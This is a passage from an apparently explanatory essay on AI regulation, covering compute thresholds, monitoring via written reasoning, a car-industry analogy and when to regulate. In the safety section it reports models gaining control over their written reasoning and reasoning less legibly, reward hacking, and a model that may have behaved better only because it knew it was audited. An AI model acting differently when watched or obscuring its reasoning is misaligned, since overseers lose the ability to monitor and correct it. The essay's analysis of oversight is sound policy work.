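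The better designed of these laws include ways to update them. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation and can designate a model that falls below it. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Kaplan's alternative combines loss with tests of the finished model, checks on whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. This would be harder to game than any single number, but a regulator would have more points to argue over.

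### Safety methods built for current models

One argument for staying with present designs is safety. Engineers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and examine the activity inside its network, but they developed both methods on today's models, so the methods may not work on different designs.

Written reasoning is informative partly because of how transformers work. Information passes up through the layers, and the top layer's result can return to the bottom only as a token of text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A model that instead returned its internal list of 8,192 16-bit numbers could pass on up to 131,072 bits at every step. It might reason better, but engineers could no longer read the steps. Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 mostly keep the safer text-only route, because the state in a linear-attention layer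 does not go back to the bottom of the network.

Even a smaller design change would require new work on the tools that examine a model's internal activity, and developers may adopt the new design before that work is ready. People outside the company that adopted the design would bear part of the burden.

Even if the architecture stays the same, the methods may stop working. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their pretraining loss falls, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that monitoring models also improve, and worries that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's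 automated audits of four recent models, the misaligned behaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being audited.

A law that required transformers would therefore protect a particular design rather than people's ability to monitor models. A better rule would require developers to show, before they deploy a new model widely, that people can still monitor it, whatever its design. An equally capable design that passed this test could replace the transformer. If a model's reasoning were unreadable, its developers would have to provide another way to supervise it.

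### How the American car industry changed direction

In the 1994 essay, Hughes argued that a mature system can change direction despite its technological momentum if several of its components come under pressure. He used the American car industry after 1970 as his example.

Public policy had helped make the American car industry strong. An essay in The New York Review of Books lists roads and favourable taxes among the policies that supported it. Then oil prices roughly quadrupled after the Arab embargo of October 1973. Drivers turned to compact imports, and Detroit lost income. Environmentalists had already won support for limits on exhaust fumes. In 1975 Congress required the average new car to reach 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, about twice the 1974 average. Engineers designed smaller and more efficient cars to meet the standard.

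The combination mattered because no single pressure was steady enough. Buyers went back to larger cars when petrol became easier to get, while manufacturers needed years to develop a new model. The legal standard gave manufacturers a target that did not change with the price of petrol, and imports let customers change before Detroit did. *From Love Affair to Troubled Marriage* (2013), an essay on the American car, describes 1973 as the point where pressures that had been building for years came together. That fits Hughes's explanation better than the idea that the embargo alone caused the change.

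The change was also limited. Americans kept driving, though in more efficient cars. Places Journal's *The Twilight of Autopia* argues that the energy crisis seemed to foretell the end of a society built around cars and that Americans ignored the warning. Manufacturers also got around the standard, which was looser for light trucks, by selling more pickups, minivans and sport utility vehicles. The average fuel economy of all new vehicles fell from 1987 to 2004. Hughes noted that refiners, manufacturers, unions and motorists had joined forces against environmental measures in Los Angeles.

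AI developers now face falling share prices, doubtful lenders, scarce electricity and local opposition. Cheap open-weight models have given customers an alternative, as compact imports did for car buyers. But those models run on the same kinds of chip in the same kinds of data centre, so they do more to lower prices than to reduce the need for computing power. Congress has also set no target with a deadline for AI comparable to the 1975 fuel-economy standard. If lenders regained their confidence and power became easier to get, the industry could return to its earlier plans, as car buyers returned to larger cars between the two oil shocks.

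### Acting now or waiting

A rule made too early may be wrong and may last. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, would have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates argued the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise it. If Congress had passed the first draft, its opponents would have needed a second law to correct it.

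A simple calculation shows what matters in this choice. Suppose a rule has an even chance of being good or bad. A good one prevents $20 billion of harm a year, and a bad one prevents none and wastes $10 billion a year. Waiting three years would show how to write a good one. Acting now then gains 0.5 × 3 × 20 = $30 billion on average. If a bad rule lasts ten years, it wastes 0.5 × 10 × 10 = $50 billion, so waiting is better. If the rule expires after three years unless lawmakers renew it, the expected waste is only $15 billion, and acting now is better. (A bad rule that lasts also delays the good one, which strengthens the case for an expiry date.)

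Adding an expiry date changed the answer even though the forecast was no better. Expiry dates also have drawbacks, because companies may delay complying with a rule they expect to lapse, and the industry gets a regular chance to weaken it. The calculation also leaves out irreversible harm. If waiting three years risked an irreversible disaster, even a rule with poor odds could be worth having.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think democracies have limited time to lead the construction of AI infrastructure. They argue that the countries that host it will influence who controls AI and what values it reflects, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. In their model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive places to build, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. On this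 view, a moratorium may give up the leverage that comes from hosting data centres.

Their financial model is good evidence that speed affects where companies build. It doesn't test the claim that the host country determines the models' values, which also depend on who owns the chips and who does the training. Countries may also have more time to catch up than current construction suggests. About two-thirds of the money goes into equipment that lasts roughly five years, so a country that missed this round could still gain ground in the next if it had power and buildings ready. It would have more trouble catching up on skills and supply contracts.

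Kapoor and colleagues, who expect adoption to be slow, put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI's failures and misuse. Software companies can fix flaws faster, hospitals can practise working without their computers, and banks can keep a second model ready. These measures do not depend on predicting which country or architecture will win, so they lose less of their value if AI's course changes. They also help against ordinary faults and attacks, so a government that overestimated the danger would not have wasted all the money.

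Resilience has limits too. It gives the public no say in how companies train their models, and some attacks may spread faster than defenders can respond. It also takes time to build, because hospitals replace their computer systems more slowly than AI companies release models. Hospitals could reduce the cost by adding the new requirements to contracts as they come up for renewal, but those with the oldest systems and longest contracts would be among the last to benefit.
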